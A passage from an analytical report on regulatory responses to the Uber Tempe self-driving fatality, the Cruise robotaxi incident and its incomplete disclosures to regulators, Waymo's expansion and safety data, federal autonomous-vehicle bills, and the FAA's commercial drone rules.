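| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
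| 2.6 | 44.6 | Reclassified her as a stationary bicycle |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Switched to an unknown object partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path; too late to steer around; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
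| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator took the steering wheel |

Uber deliberately included the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In an emergency, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It gave the operator no warning during that second. Afterwards it would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. If a crash was unavoidable, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the impact. The little speed the car did lose came mostly from preparing for a right turn at the next junction.

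The Volvo had its own system for detecting pedestrians and braking, but Uber had set it to switch off whenever the self-driving software was on. This was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed the sensors worked perfectly, but a British research centre, Thatcham, also tested a standard XC90 on a track with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

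The operator, who was the last safeguard, had a television show streaming on her phone throughout the trip and looked down towards it for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and looked up again about 1 second before it. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and avoid the crash.

### The safety culture at Uber

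The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and traced several contributing causes to Uber's "inadequate safety culture." The second finding seems more useful, because people are bad at watching a machine that rarely fails, and a company that relies on them to prevent accidents should expect lapses. This operator had already completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode.

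Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones and dismissed nine of them. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the footage unless someone reported a problem. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew from two people to one so that it could run more cars. It had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and operators told investigators that they routinely saw people crossing outside crosswalks, but the software still didn't account for this.

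The NTSB also found that Arizona's insufficient oversight contributed to the crash, as did Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk, probably while impaired by methamphetamine. Bruce Landsberg, the board's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable". The board criticized NHTSA for relying on voluntary reports that it did not evaluate, because these could not show whether anyone was testing safely. Only 16 developers had submitted a report, while 62 held test permits in California alone. The board recommended that NHTSA require and assess the reports, and that Arizona require an application with a plan for managing inattentive operators.

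The crash had few legal consequences. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and in March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. The car's operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

### How far the halt reached

Uber stopped all testing on public roads the day after the crash. On 20 March an official at Arizona's transport department told Reuters that existing law was sufficient and that the state had no immediate plans for new rules. According to the Reuters report, carried by Insurance Journal, more than 600 self-driving vehicles were being tested in the state. On 26 March, after watching the video of the crash, Governor Ducey suspended Uber's right to test in Arizona. The order did not apply to any other developer.

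Other companies decided for themselves whether to keep testing. Toyota paused its American road tests, citing the emotional effect on its test drivers. Officials in Massachusetts asked local firms to stop road tests for a few days, and the Boston start-up nuTonomy did so. Waymo (Google's sister company), Ford and Nissan kept testing, according to Bloomberg's *Regulators Are Asleep at the Wheel on Self-Driving Cars*.

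Ducey had some basis for treating Uber and Waymo differently, though DeArman objects that his reasons cannot have been purely about safety, since Waymo's cars had also been in collisions. Three days before the suspension, the New York Times reported from internal documents that Uber was struggling to get its cars to go 13 miles without a human stepping in, while Waymo's averaged 5,600. Firms count interventions differently and test on different roads, but these differences are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 400-fold. Most other developers also kept a second employee in the car.

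If Arizona misjudged its response, it probably did too little. It suspended only Uber, the firm with the demonstrated failures, and put no burden on the others. But in November 2019 the NTSB noted that another developer could still test in Arizona as Uber had, with one unsupervised operator at 45 mph and no plan for keeping that operator alert. An application process like the one the NTSB proposed would have been a small burden for any careful firm.

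Outside Arizona, some rules loosened and others tightened. In April 2018 California went ahead with regulations that let companies apply to test with nobody in the car. Pennsylvania, where Uber also tested, published guidance in July, and state officials said the crash had significantly influenced it. Under the guidance, a developer testing above 25 mph needed either two people in the car or extra training for one. The state's permit was formally voluntary, but all six developers testing there had one by late 2019.

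Uber stopped testing self-driving cars on public roads for nine months. It closed its Tempe operation, which had employed 254 operators, in May 2018 and resumed testing in Pittsburgh on 20 December. The cars drove a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, with two people in each car, a camera that alerted supervisors when the driver looked away, and Volvo's braking system switched on. Engineers had changed the frequency of Uber's radars so that they no longer conflicted with Volvo's. Uber's simulation showed that its September 2018 software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact. The fixes took months and were well within Uber's ability, so it is hard to argue that the pause did more harm than good.

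Uber's self-driving unit still attracted investors after the crash, raising $1 billion in April 2019 at a valuation of more than $7 billion. By 2020 it was testing in Pittsburgh, Dallas, Washington and Toronto. In December 2020 Uber sold it to Aurora, another self-driving developer, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal. By then the pandemic had badly damaged Uber's ride business, and the company was shedding expensive projects. The crash delayed the unit's work and hurt its reputation, but a profitable Uber probably would not have sold it.

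### Did the death kill the federal bills?

The AV START Act had stalled before Herzberg died. Its sponsors had hoped to pass it in late 2017 by unanimous consent, a quick route that any one senator can block, but Dianne Feinstein, Richard Blumenthal and Ed Markey blocked it. On 14 March 2018, four days before the crash, they and two other Democrats published a letter objecting that the bill would displace state safety rules indefinitely, even if federal standards were never issued. The next day, Insurance Journal's *Democratic Senators Call for Changes in Federal Autonomous Vehicle Bill* (2018) described the bill as stalled. Consumer groups had also complained on 2 March that the bill did nothing about forced arbitration, the contract terms that keep customers' disputes out of court.

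The crash gave opponents a new argument. The day after it, a coalition of consumer and safety groups asked senators to delay the bill until the NTSB had finished its investigation (Consumer Federation of America, *Consumer and Safety Groups Urge Senators to Delay Consideration*, 2018). On 23 March ten Democratic senators wrote to developers about forced arbitration, noting that if Herzberg had been an Uber passenger, the company's terms might have prevented her family from suing. Twice as many senators signed this letter as the one before the crash, which suggests that the death widened the opposition, although the two letters concerned different complaints.

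Frederick Hill, the Senate committee's spokesman, told Bloomberg that he expected 85 of the 100 senators to vote for the bill and knew of nobody who had changed sides. Hill had good reason to sound confident, but a bill can stall for lack of unanimous consent even when a large majority supports it.

Later events that year also suggest that the older disputes mattered most. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles*, supporters circulated a new draft in December 2018 that clarified its override of state law and legal liability, set deadlines for federal safety standards, and added studies of cybersecurity and of vulnerable road users. Only the study of vulnerable road users has an obvious link to Tempe. Feinstein, Blumenthal and Markey still refused to support it. Privacy groups, in a letter published by the Center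 for Auto Safety (2018), opposed the draft because it would override state privacy laws. Supporters considered attaching the bill to a year-end spending package, but a fight over President Trump's border wall took over Congress's attention, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

*Issues in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Deployment* (2021), from the non-partisan Congressional Research Service, similarly attributes the Senate's failure to vote on the bill to concerns about the override and about exempting large numbers of vehicles from safety standards. It does not mention Herzberg's death in that connection. The death probably made a stalled bill harder to rescue. It is also unclear whether the bill's failure counts as a tougher regulatory reaction, because developers did not get the exemptions they wanted but also avoided mandatory safety reports.

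### Did it slow the industry?

The same Congressional Research Service report contains the most quotable support for the claim that the industry suffered. It says the pace of commercialisation "slowed after" the death, without quite saying that the death caused the slowdown. The reason it gives is that the crash highlighted how hard it is for software to replicate human decisions. It also notes that testing had increased significantly in recent years.

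California's figures show that increase. Developers with permits there must report their self-driving miles for each year from December to November. The total quadrupled from roughly 500,000 miles in 2017 to 2 million in 2018, the year of the crash, even though Uber had let its California permit lapse. It rose to 2.9 million in 2019, fell to about 2 million in 2020, when the pandemic kept cars off the road, and doubled to about 4 million in 2021. Waymo and General Motors' Cruise drove most of the miles, so smaller developers could have given up without much effect on the totals. Still, the industry had no slump in testing to recover from.

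Companies were slower to start selling rides. Two days after the crash, General Motors said it would keep to its plan of launching a robotaxi service in 2019, but it missed that date. Waymo, however, opened its ride service in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, in December 2018. If regulation or local hostility had been the main obstacle, it should have been worst there. The more likely explanation is that the technology wasn't ready, and that the crash made executives more willing to admit it. FreightWaves' *Uber AV crash spotlights federal inaction on safety* describes the crash as a widely recognised turning point, after which companies talked less about speed and more about caution.

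The public became more nervous after the crash. The motorists' association AAA found that the share of American drivers afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car had fallen from 78 per cent in early 2017 to 63 per cent late that year. It rose to 73 per cent soon after the crash and was 71 per cent in early 2019, so the crash seems to have undone about half of the earlier improvement. Some of the fear turned violent in Arizona, where people slashed tyres and threw rocks at Waymo's vans. One man who waved a revolver at a van told police that he despised driverless cars and referred to Herzberg's death. Waymo kept operating there despite the attacks.

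### The crash-reporting order of 2021

NHTSA did not adopt the NTSB's main proposal. It replied to the recommendations in March 2020, but FreightWaves reported later that year that the government's latest guidance and a new transparency scheme contained nothing on tighter safety standards. By then, 23 of the 66 companies with California permits had submitted a voluntary self-assessment, and an NTSB manager called some of these "marketing brochures".

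In June 2021, more than three years after the Tempe crash, the federal regulator NHTSA ordered companies to report crashes involving self-driving cars and cars with advanced driver assistance, such as Tesla's Autopilot. Companies had one day after learning of a crash to notify NHTSA if the system had been in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash killed someone, put someone in hospital, involved a pedestrian or cyclist, set off an airbag or left a vehicle needing a tow. Operators of self-driving cars also had to report minor crashes every month. Companies that failed to report could face heavy fines.

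NHTSA's crash-reporting order was probably not a reaction to Tempe alone. A new administration took office in January 2021, and in April two men died in Texas in the crash of a Tesla that reportedly had nobody in the driver's seat. The order resembles the American response to Jesse Gelsinger's death, when officials mostly demanded information that researchers already had. Developers could still test without first showing anyone a safety plan, so the order would not have stopped Uber from putting a lone operator in the car, but it made it much harder for companies to hide crashes. NHTSA relaxed the order in 2025, giving companies five days to report instead of one, and a House bill introduced in 2026 would make the crash database permanent.

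## Robotaxis after the Cruise incident of 2023

On 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco whom a human driver had already hit, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived. The Uber car in Tempe had killed Elaine Herzberg with no other driver involved, yet Uber resumed testing after nine months. Cruise never carried another passenger without a human driver, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis 14 months after the crash. California's rules, which were much stricter than Arizona's, explain part of the difference, but Cruise's statements to officials the next day probably explain more.

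### California's two regulators

California is the clearest American example of regulating self-driving cars in advance. A company needs permission from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put the cars on the road, and from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which also regulates limousines and ride-hailing, to carry passengers. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a human driver, testing without one, and deployment to the public. The CPUC has its own series of permits, the last of which allows a company to charge for driverless rides.

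The California DMV can suspend a permit immediately if it finds an unreasonable risk to the public. The company may ask for a hearing, but the suspension stays in force in the meantime, and the agency's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) notes that there is "no set time for a suspension". Arizona had no permit to suspend in 2018, so its governor had to act by letter.

California expanded the service quickly despite having two regulators. According to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023), the city had asked the CPUC to set safety requirements before letting the robotaxis expand. The CPUC voted 3 to 1 on 10 August 2023 to let Cruise and Waymo charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, the DMV asked Cruise to halve its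 fleet, and Cruise agreed. Cruise was therefore already in some trouble with the DMV before October.

### The crash

The most detailed accounts are reports by two firms that Cruise hired, the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent. Cruise (2024) filed both with the CPUC.

At about 9:29 p.m. an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side when a red light turned green. A woman was crossing in front of them against the pedestrian signal and had stopped in the Nissan's lane. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the Cruise car's lane. She landed about 0.8 seconds before the Cruise car reached her. It began to brake a quarter of a second before the impact and hit her at 18.6 mph. The Nissan's driver fled.

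Exponent concluded that a careful human in the Cruise car's position would probably have hit her too. It did list one failing before the impact, which was that the software had predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman that were consistent with a collision but did not account for the possibility that she might end up in the Cruise car's lane. A cautious driver who saw that collision coming might have slowed down.

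Software errors caused the dragging. The car stopped with the woman underneath it, but for less than a tenth of a second. Cruise had programmed its cars to make an emergency stop after some collisions, including frontal ones with a pedestrian, and to pull over out of traffic after less serious ones. Just before the impact, the car's lidar detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her at the side of the car and made the car pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but a map error kept the software from recognizing this. The car drove on at up to 7.7 mph and stopped for good only because one of its wheels was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault. Exponent noted that an attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and would have stopped to look.

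### What Cruise told officials

At 3:45 the next morning a Cruise engineer told colleagues in a message that the car had moved with the woman under it. More than 100 employees knew before the company's first meetings with officials that day. Senior managers were preoccupied with early news stories that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. They decided to show officials a 45-second video of the whole crash without explaining it, and nobody in those first meetings mentioned the dragging aloud. The engineer's internet connection faltered during the briefings for the mayor's office, the federal regulator NHTSA and the DMV, so the officials probably didn't see the footage clearly. That afternoon the video played properly for the city's transport, police and fire departments. One official asked whether the car had moved with the woman underneath, and Cruise's staff said it had.

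The California DMV (2023) gave a harsher account in its suspension order. It wrote that the footage it saw ended at the car's first stop, and that it learned about the second movement from another agency. Quinn Emanuel could not establish which video Cruise had played. Cruise gave the DMV the full video ten days later. It sent NHTSA a copy the day after the crash, but its required one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA both omitted the dragging. Cruise had left these reports mainly to a paralegal. It also kept showing journalists a video that ended before its car reached the woman, even after managers knew what happened next. On the day of the suspension, Cruise announced that it had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, "including the full video".

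Quinn Emanuel found no proof that anyone at Cruise had meant to deceive. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and argued that a company planning a cover-up would not have sent the full video to one agency while hiding it from another. That argument is reasonable, but the firm also found some evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV failed to notice the dragging. It interviewed 88 current and former Cruise staff and contractors but none of the regulators. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included General Motors, and that the report quotes Cruise's internal discussions at length but does not mention General Motors' own.

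In November 2024, ten months after the report, Cruise accepted responsibility for a federal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. A company may accept such wording to avoid a trial, but that wording is hard to reconcile with the lawyers' finding.

### The penalties and the end of Cruise

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash. It said it did so because the car had moved with a person underneath it and Cruise had failed to disclose this. Cruise could still test with human drivers. Within days the company stopped its driverless cars in every market, including Arizona and Texas, where the California order did not apply. In November it recalled the software on 950 vehicles and prepared an update that would have kept the car still after the impact. Its chief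 executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned that month. In December Cruise dismissed other leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff.

The fines were small compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had already spent on Cruise. NHTSA fined Cruise $1.5 million in September 2024 over the incomplete reports (*Cruise fined $500K for submitting a false report*, 2024), and a consent order also required a plan for better reporting, according to CarPro. The criminal case ended in a $500,000 fine and a deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the agreement within three years (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise first offered the CPUC $75,000 and eventually paid $112,500. It also reportedly paid the injured woman between $8 million and $12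 million.

On 10 December 2024 General Motors announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis and move the engineers to its driver-assistance systems. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition. By then Cruise had resumed driving in several cities with humans at the wheel, and Uber had agreed to offer its cars to riders in 2025, so no regulator had ruled out a return. But the suspension stopped Cruise from earning fares in its main market while Waymo was expanding there. This seems to have made General Motors unwilling to keep supporting an already expensive project.

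The best argument that the suspension was an overreaction is that Cruise didn't cause the first collision and probably couldn't have avoided the second. Cruise also said that this was the first time one of its cars had injured a pedestrian in more than five million miles. But every car in the fleet ran the software that had mistaken a person under the car for a collision at the side, so the next such crash could have ended the same way. Officials also couldn't assess the danger if the company left out the worst part of what had happened. The DMV suspended only Cruise, and required it to show that it had corrected the problems before the suspension could be lifted. Given what officials knew in October 2023, the suspension looks proportionate. Its clearest harm was to competition, because San Francisco lost one of its two driverless taxi services.

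A federal crash-reporting rule also did much to make the outcome harsher than in Tempe. In 2018 Uber had no legal duty to describe its crash to NHTSA. A 2021 order created that duty, and both the $1.5 million fine and the criminal charge arose from reports that Cruise filed under it. The order made it an offence to omit the dragging from those reports, though it could not have prevented the crash.

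### Waymo's growth

Waymo operated on the same streets as Cruise, under the same two agencies, but kept its permits and continued to grow. This suggests that neither public fear nor industry-wide rules caused the slump. In February 2024, the CPUC suspended its review of Waymo's plan to expand to Los Angeles and the San Francisco peninsula, and a crowd in San Francisco set fire to an empty Waymo car. The CPUC approved the expansion on 1 March, and neither event had a lasting effect on the company's growth.

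Waymo was giving 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and about 500,000 in spring 2026. More recent figures cover only California, where the company must report to the CPUC. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) puts rides there at about 357,000 a week in September 2026, up from a previous peak of 330,400 in April. If California still accounted for two-thirds of Waymo's rides, as it did in spring, the national total would have been about 540,000 a week. It was probably higher, since Waymo opened its services in Dallas and Houston to everyone in August.

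Growth has not yet made the business profitable. Hong (2026), in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the division of Alphabet that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. The division has other businesses, so not all of the loss is Waymo's. Investors seem willing to wait. They put in $16 billion in February, and lenders added $5 billion in October, when the service covered 15 American cities. But 47.9 per cent of the miles that Waymo drove in California that summer had no passenger aboard, up from 41.1 per cent in the spring.

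The robotaxi industry has therefore recovered, whether measured by rides or by working products, but the recovery came largely through one company and did little for investors in Cruise. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox began carrying passengers in 2025, but on a much smaller scale than that company.

### How safe Waymo's cars are

In September 2026 Waymo published its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June. Waymo reported 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had, 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, and 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians.

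According to its safety pages, Waymo divides its number of crashes by the miles driven and compares the result with an estimate for human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. The September figures cover Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The count includes crashes that were another driver's fault, which makes it harder for Waymo to improve its results by blaming other drivers. The estimate for human drivers is less certain, because people don't report every minor crash to the police and researchers have to estimate how many are missing. Waymo reports its own crashes to NHTSA under the same order that Cruise violated.

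Waymo estimates that it had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, an 82 per cent reduction. That implies about 1,025 expected crashes and about 185 actual ones. Chance could not plausibly explain a gap that large, although the true gap could be smaller if the human benchmark is poor.

The figure for serious crashes depends on far fewer events. An earlier release, from Waymo (2026), covered 220 million miles and estimated 47 fewer serious or fatal crashes, a 94 per cent reduction. That implies about 50 expected crashes and 3 actual ones, so a few more would noticeably change the percentage. Deaths are rarer still, at roughly 1.2 per 100 million miles on American roads. At that rate, about three deaths would be expected over the distance Waymo has driven, which is too few to show whether its cars prevent deaths.

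Outside assessments are favourable but seldom fully independent. A study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88 per cent fewer liability claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries over 25 million miles. In a release published by Waymo, Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan Transportation Research Institute praised the comparisons as careful and consistent between cities. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review, but that analysts are concerned that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has mapped. The results don't show how the cars would do on unfamiliar rural roads.

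Hubbard's figures come from data that Waymo itself supplies to the California Public Utilities Commission. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California in the third quarter of 2026, down from 291 in the second, while driving 18 per cent more miles. The rate of 6.0 collisions per million miles was the lowest in the seven quarters for which the commission has published data in this format. The count includes any contact, however slight.

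### New incidents in 2026

On 23 January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. NHTSA and the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, both opened investigations, but the service continued. Waymo said that it had contacted NHTSA on the day of the crash. Cruise had contacted the agency the morning after its own crash, but did not report that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

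Waymo also had to recall the software in more than 3,000 cars in December 2025, after some had driven past stopped school buses. In April 2026 one of its cars drove into flood water in Texas, and Waymo then recalled about 3,500 vehicles, according to a report linked in ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Both recalls were software updates, so the cars did not have to leave service for long.

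A bigger interruption came in the spring, when Waymo stopped using freeways for more than two months. Rides in California fell to about 288,000 a week in July and August, 13 per cent below the April peak, then set a record in September after the cars returned to the freeways. Hubbard thinks the pause may explain the dip, though the fleet also seems to have grown faster than demand. Either way, the industry's largest slump of the year lasted about four months and resulted from a company's own decision.

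The crash most like Cruise's happened in Dallas on 7 August 2026, three days after Waymo opened its service there to the public. According to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026), police said that a car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, and he died. On that account, a human driver started the crash, as in the Cruise incident. In January 2025, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles waiting at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man. Few people would blame the Waymo, which was stationary. A death blamed squarely on a robotaxi's own driving would test public tolerance more than any of these.

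California's regulators became more permissive during the year. In mid-August the CPUC allowed Waymo to expand across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego, 18 counties in all. The commission had pursued Cruise over its disclosures, so its approval of a competitor's expansion suggests that it had been reacting more to Cruise than to the technology.

### Federal bills and rules

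Congress still hadn't settled the dispute over state and federal powers that stalled the bills of 2017 and 2018. A new SELF DRIVE Act would let each manufacturer exempt up to 90,000 vehicles a year from standards written for human drivers, up from 2,500, and would require companies to make a case that their cars are safe. It would also override more state law. It passed a House subcommittee in February 2026 by 12 votes to 11. The 2017 bill had passed its full committee by 54 votes to 0, so the industry had less support in the House after eight years of experience than before the first pedestrian died. Partisanship had also grown, and we can't tell from the votes how much of the drop in support it explains.

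Self-driving trucks may have an easier route to federal legislation. In May 2026 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the House transport committee introduced the BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion bill for roads, bridges, transit and rail. The committee approved provisions on self-driving trucks that month. Contested rules are more likely to pass in a spending bill that Congress needs to renew than in a separate bill, as supporters of the AV START Act had recognised in 2018. The National Association of Counties (NACo, 2026) still described the bill as a proposal in July.

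Other measures respond directly to robotaxis' behaviour on the road. ABC7 San Francisco's *New federal bill introduced by Bay Area lawmaker targets robotaxis* (2026) reports that Kevin Mullin, a California Democrat, introduced a bill in July that would set national standards to keep the cars from obstructing emergency services. The same month, Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was developing safety requirements for how self-driving cars behave. If the administration finishes these rules, they will replace part of the voluntary approach that the NTSB criticised after Tempe, when Waymo is already giving hundreds of thousands of rides a week.

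## Commercial drones: strict rules before any death

American officials stopped gene therapy trials and self-driving tests after people had died, but they restricted commercial drones before any death. In 2007 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airspace, barred businesses from flying drones without its approval, and it has since loosened that restriction in stages. Commercial drones have not yet caused a widely known death. The industry is therefore a test of whether advance rules can prevent a backlash, and of how much harm such rules do when nothing goes badly wrong.

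### The ban on flying for business

A drone is an aircraft with no pilot on board. *Unmanned Aircraft Operations in the National Airspace System* (2007), an FAA policy, described designs ranging from about four ounces to more than 25,600 pounds and said that nobody could fly them in American airspace without specific authority. Public bodies such as the border police could apply for a certificate covering a particular operation. Hobbyists could keep flying model aircraft under voluntary guidance from 1981, which advised them to stay below 400 feet and away from schools and hospitals. Businesses needed an airworthiness certificate, as they would for any other aircraft, and the FAA was issuing only an experimental kind that covered research, crew training and market surveys. It had issued five of these, and companies that held one still could not fly for hire.

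This policy regulated flights by their purpose, with little regard for their danger. A farmer could photograph a field for fun with a two-pound model, but needed the FAA's permission to do the same thing to check on the crop. The FAA promised to study a separate category for small, slow drones that stay within the operator's sight, but that category took nine years to arrive.

In the notice, the FAA cited the hazard to other aircraft and to people on the ground, but no accident. Private pilots had been pressing it to act. In *UAVs must straighten up and fly right, FAA says* (2007), their association, AOPA, called the growing number of drone designs a potential "three-dimensional minefield" for its members.

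Officials expected the restriction to be temporary. AIN (2007), an aviation news service, quoted an FAA official who told an industry meeting that routine flights would not come before 2011. AIN's *The Story Behind Part 107, the Small UAS Rule* (2016) cites former FAA executives who recalled attempts, starting around 2003, to draft a small-drone rule. It attributes the delay to indifferent leadership, bureaucracy, disagreements between agencies, outside pressure and the difficulty of the subject.

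Congress eventually gave the FAA until 30 September 2015 to integrate drones safely into American airspace, under a law that President Obama signed on 14 February 2012 (Werfelman, *Joining In*, 2012). The law let the government approve low-risk flights individually in the meantime. It also barred the FAA from writing new rules for hobbyists who followed a national club's safety guidelines, even if their drones were similar to commercial ones.

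### The Pirker case

By early 2014 many businesses were ignoring the ban. *The Passive Regulator*, an analysis by the American law firm Jones Day, describes news presenters showing drone footage of houses for sale and then telling viewers that no restrictions applied. The FAA had issued fewer than 120 experimental certificates. It seldom punished anyone, and when it did, it usually charged the pilot with reckless flying rather than flying for business.

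One of those charges became the test case for the FAA's authority. In October 2011 a client paid Raphael Pirker to film the University of Virginia campus from a small remote-controlled aircraft. The FAA alleged that Pirker had flown it through a tunnel carrying traffic, within about 100 feet of an active heliport, and straight at someone on a pavement who had to dodge. It demanded $10,000. In March 2014 an administrative judge, Patrick Geraghty, threw out the penalty. He reasoned that the FAA had long treated model aircraft as separate from "aircraft", and that on the agency's reading its rules would cover a paper plane.

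The NTSB, which also hears appeals in such cases, reversed the ruling that November, holding in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) that an aircraft is any device used for flight, "manned or unmanned, large or small". It sent the case back for a hearing on whether Pirker had flown recklessly. Pirker settled in January 2015 for $1,100 without admitting fault.

The board decided only that the existing prohibition on reckless flying covered drones, though the decision is often remembered as a victory for the commercial ban. It did not settle whether the FAA could forbid a careful flight for business through a policy notice, and Jones Day thought it fair to argue that the agency could not. The ban, imposed before any death, may therefore not have been binding for its first nine years.

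### From exemptions to a general rule

In 2014 the FAA began granting exemptions to companies, starting with six that made aerial film and video. Each company had to apply and wait for a decision. By August 2016 it had granted 5,551 of these exemptions, according to the trade publication Commercial UAV News (2026).

The general rule, Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016, eleven months after the deadline Congress had set. It lets anyone with a remote pilot certificate fly a registered drone weighing less than 55 pounds for business without seeking approval for each job. Originally, pilots had to fly by day and keep the drone in sight, below 400 feet and away from uninvolved people. They could apply for a waiver by showing that a flight outside these limits would be safe.

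| Date | Type of permission | Number issued |
|---|---|---|
| February 2007 | Experimental certificate | 5 |
| Early 2014 | Experimental certificate | Fewer than 120 |
| August 2016 | Exemption for one operator | 5,551 |
| August 2017 | Remote pilot certificate | More than 59,000 |
| December 2025 | Remote pilot certificate | More than 493,000 |

The rows count slightly different things, since an exemption usually covered a company and a certificate covers a person. Some people with certificates also no longer fly. But no plausible correction would remove a tenfold rise in one year. Businesses also registered more than 79,000 drones in that first year, and Commercial UAV News credits the rule with creating the modern American drone industry. However, it is a trade publication with an interest in celebrating the anniversary. Drones were also getting cheaper and better, so some of the growth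 would probably have come anyway.

The FAA loosened the limits gradually. In 2017 it began letting companies automate approvals for flights near airports, and most approvals now take seconds. In April 2021 it allowed some flights at night and over people without a waiver. But it also began requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and location.

Flights beyond the pilot's sight still mostly need individual approval. They matter a great deal commercially, because a drone that delivers packages or inspects pipelines is not much use if somebody has to follow it around. As before 2016, companies have had to ask the FAA for waivers or exemptions. Congress again set deadlines in 2024, and the FAA again missed the first of them, publishing its proposed rule, Part 108, on 7 August 2025, eleven months late. The White House has been reviewing the final version since 10 July 2026. Ryan (2026)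 reported on 3 December, in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, that the deadline for issuing it is 7 December.

The hardest problem in Part 108 is the collision risk that worried private pilots in 2007. In some airspace, the proposal would require crewed aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position electronically to give way to drones. The FAA reopened public comments on this in January 2026. Ryan adds that Congress's auditors later found gaps in the agency's planning for how drones and crewed aircraft would avoid each other. Badgi (2026), in *Beyond Line of Sight*, expects the rule to make routine flights possible for emergency services, infrastructure inspection and deliveries if the FAA gets the safety design right.

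### The deaths

The best-documented American death involved a hobbyist's model helicopter with long, fast blades. On 5 September 2013, Roman Pirozek Jr., 19, was flying it in a Brooklyn park when it struck him in the head and killed him. He was an experienced flier, the park had a designated area for model aircraft, and his father was vice president of the local club. In *Teen Killed By Remote-Controlled Helicopter in NY Park*, a spokesman for the national model aircraft association told Fox News Radio that he believed it was the second such death in the United States. Flying's *Teen Dies After RC Helicopter Accident* dates the previous one to 2003.

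Police investigated Pirozek's death, but the FAA did not tighten its rules for model aircraft, and the 2012 law left it little room to do so. The 2003 death had not led to new federal rules either. Both deaths involved model aircraft, which the FAA had left to voluntary guidance and clubs, while it kept a real-estate photographer from flying a much lighter drone.

An Austrian-made helicopter drone crashed into its control vehicle during a test flight near Incheon, South Korea, in May 2012, killing an engineer who worked for the manufacturer. It weighed far more than any camera drone, and armed forces were its main customers. In August 2016 a woman died in a car crash in London while police were investigating reports of a drone over Wandsworth prison. *Woman accidentally killed in London drone incident* (Cafolla, 2016) noted that this was reportedly the first drone-related death outside military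 use, which was wrong given the Incheon crash. The claim also shows how loosely people use "drone-related", because the drone was involved in the events that led to her death but hit nobody.

The English-language press has probably missed other deaths. Farm drones are the most likely cause, since they are heavy, carry large propellers and work close to their operators. DroneDJ's *DJI agri drones boom globally, US farmers left behind* (2026) gives the Chinese manufacturer's own figure of more than 600,000 in use, and it would be surprising if none of them had ever killed anyone. In a country where farm drones are ordinary equipment, such a death would count as a farm accident, much like a death under a tractor, and would be unlikely to set off the kind of reaction that a first fatal incident does.

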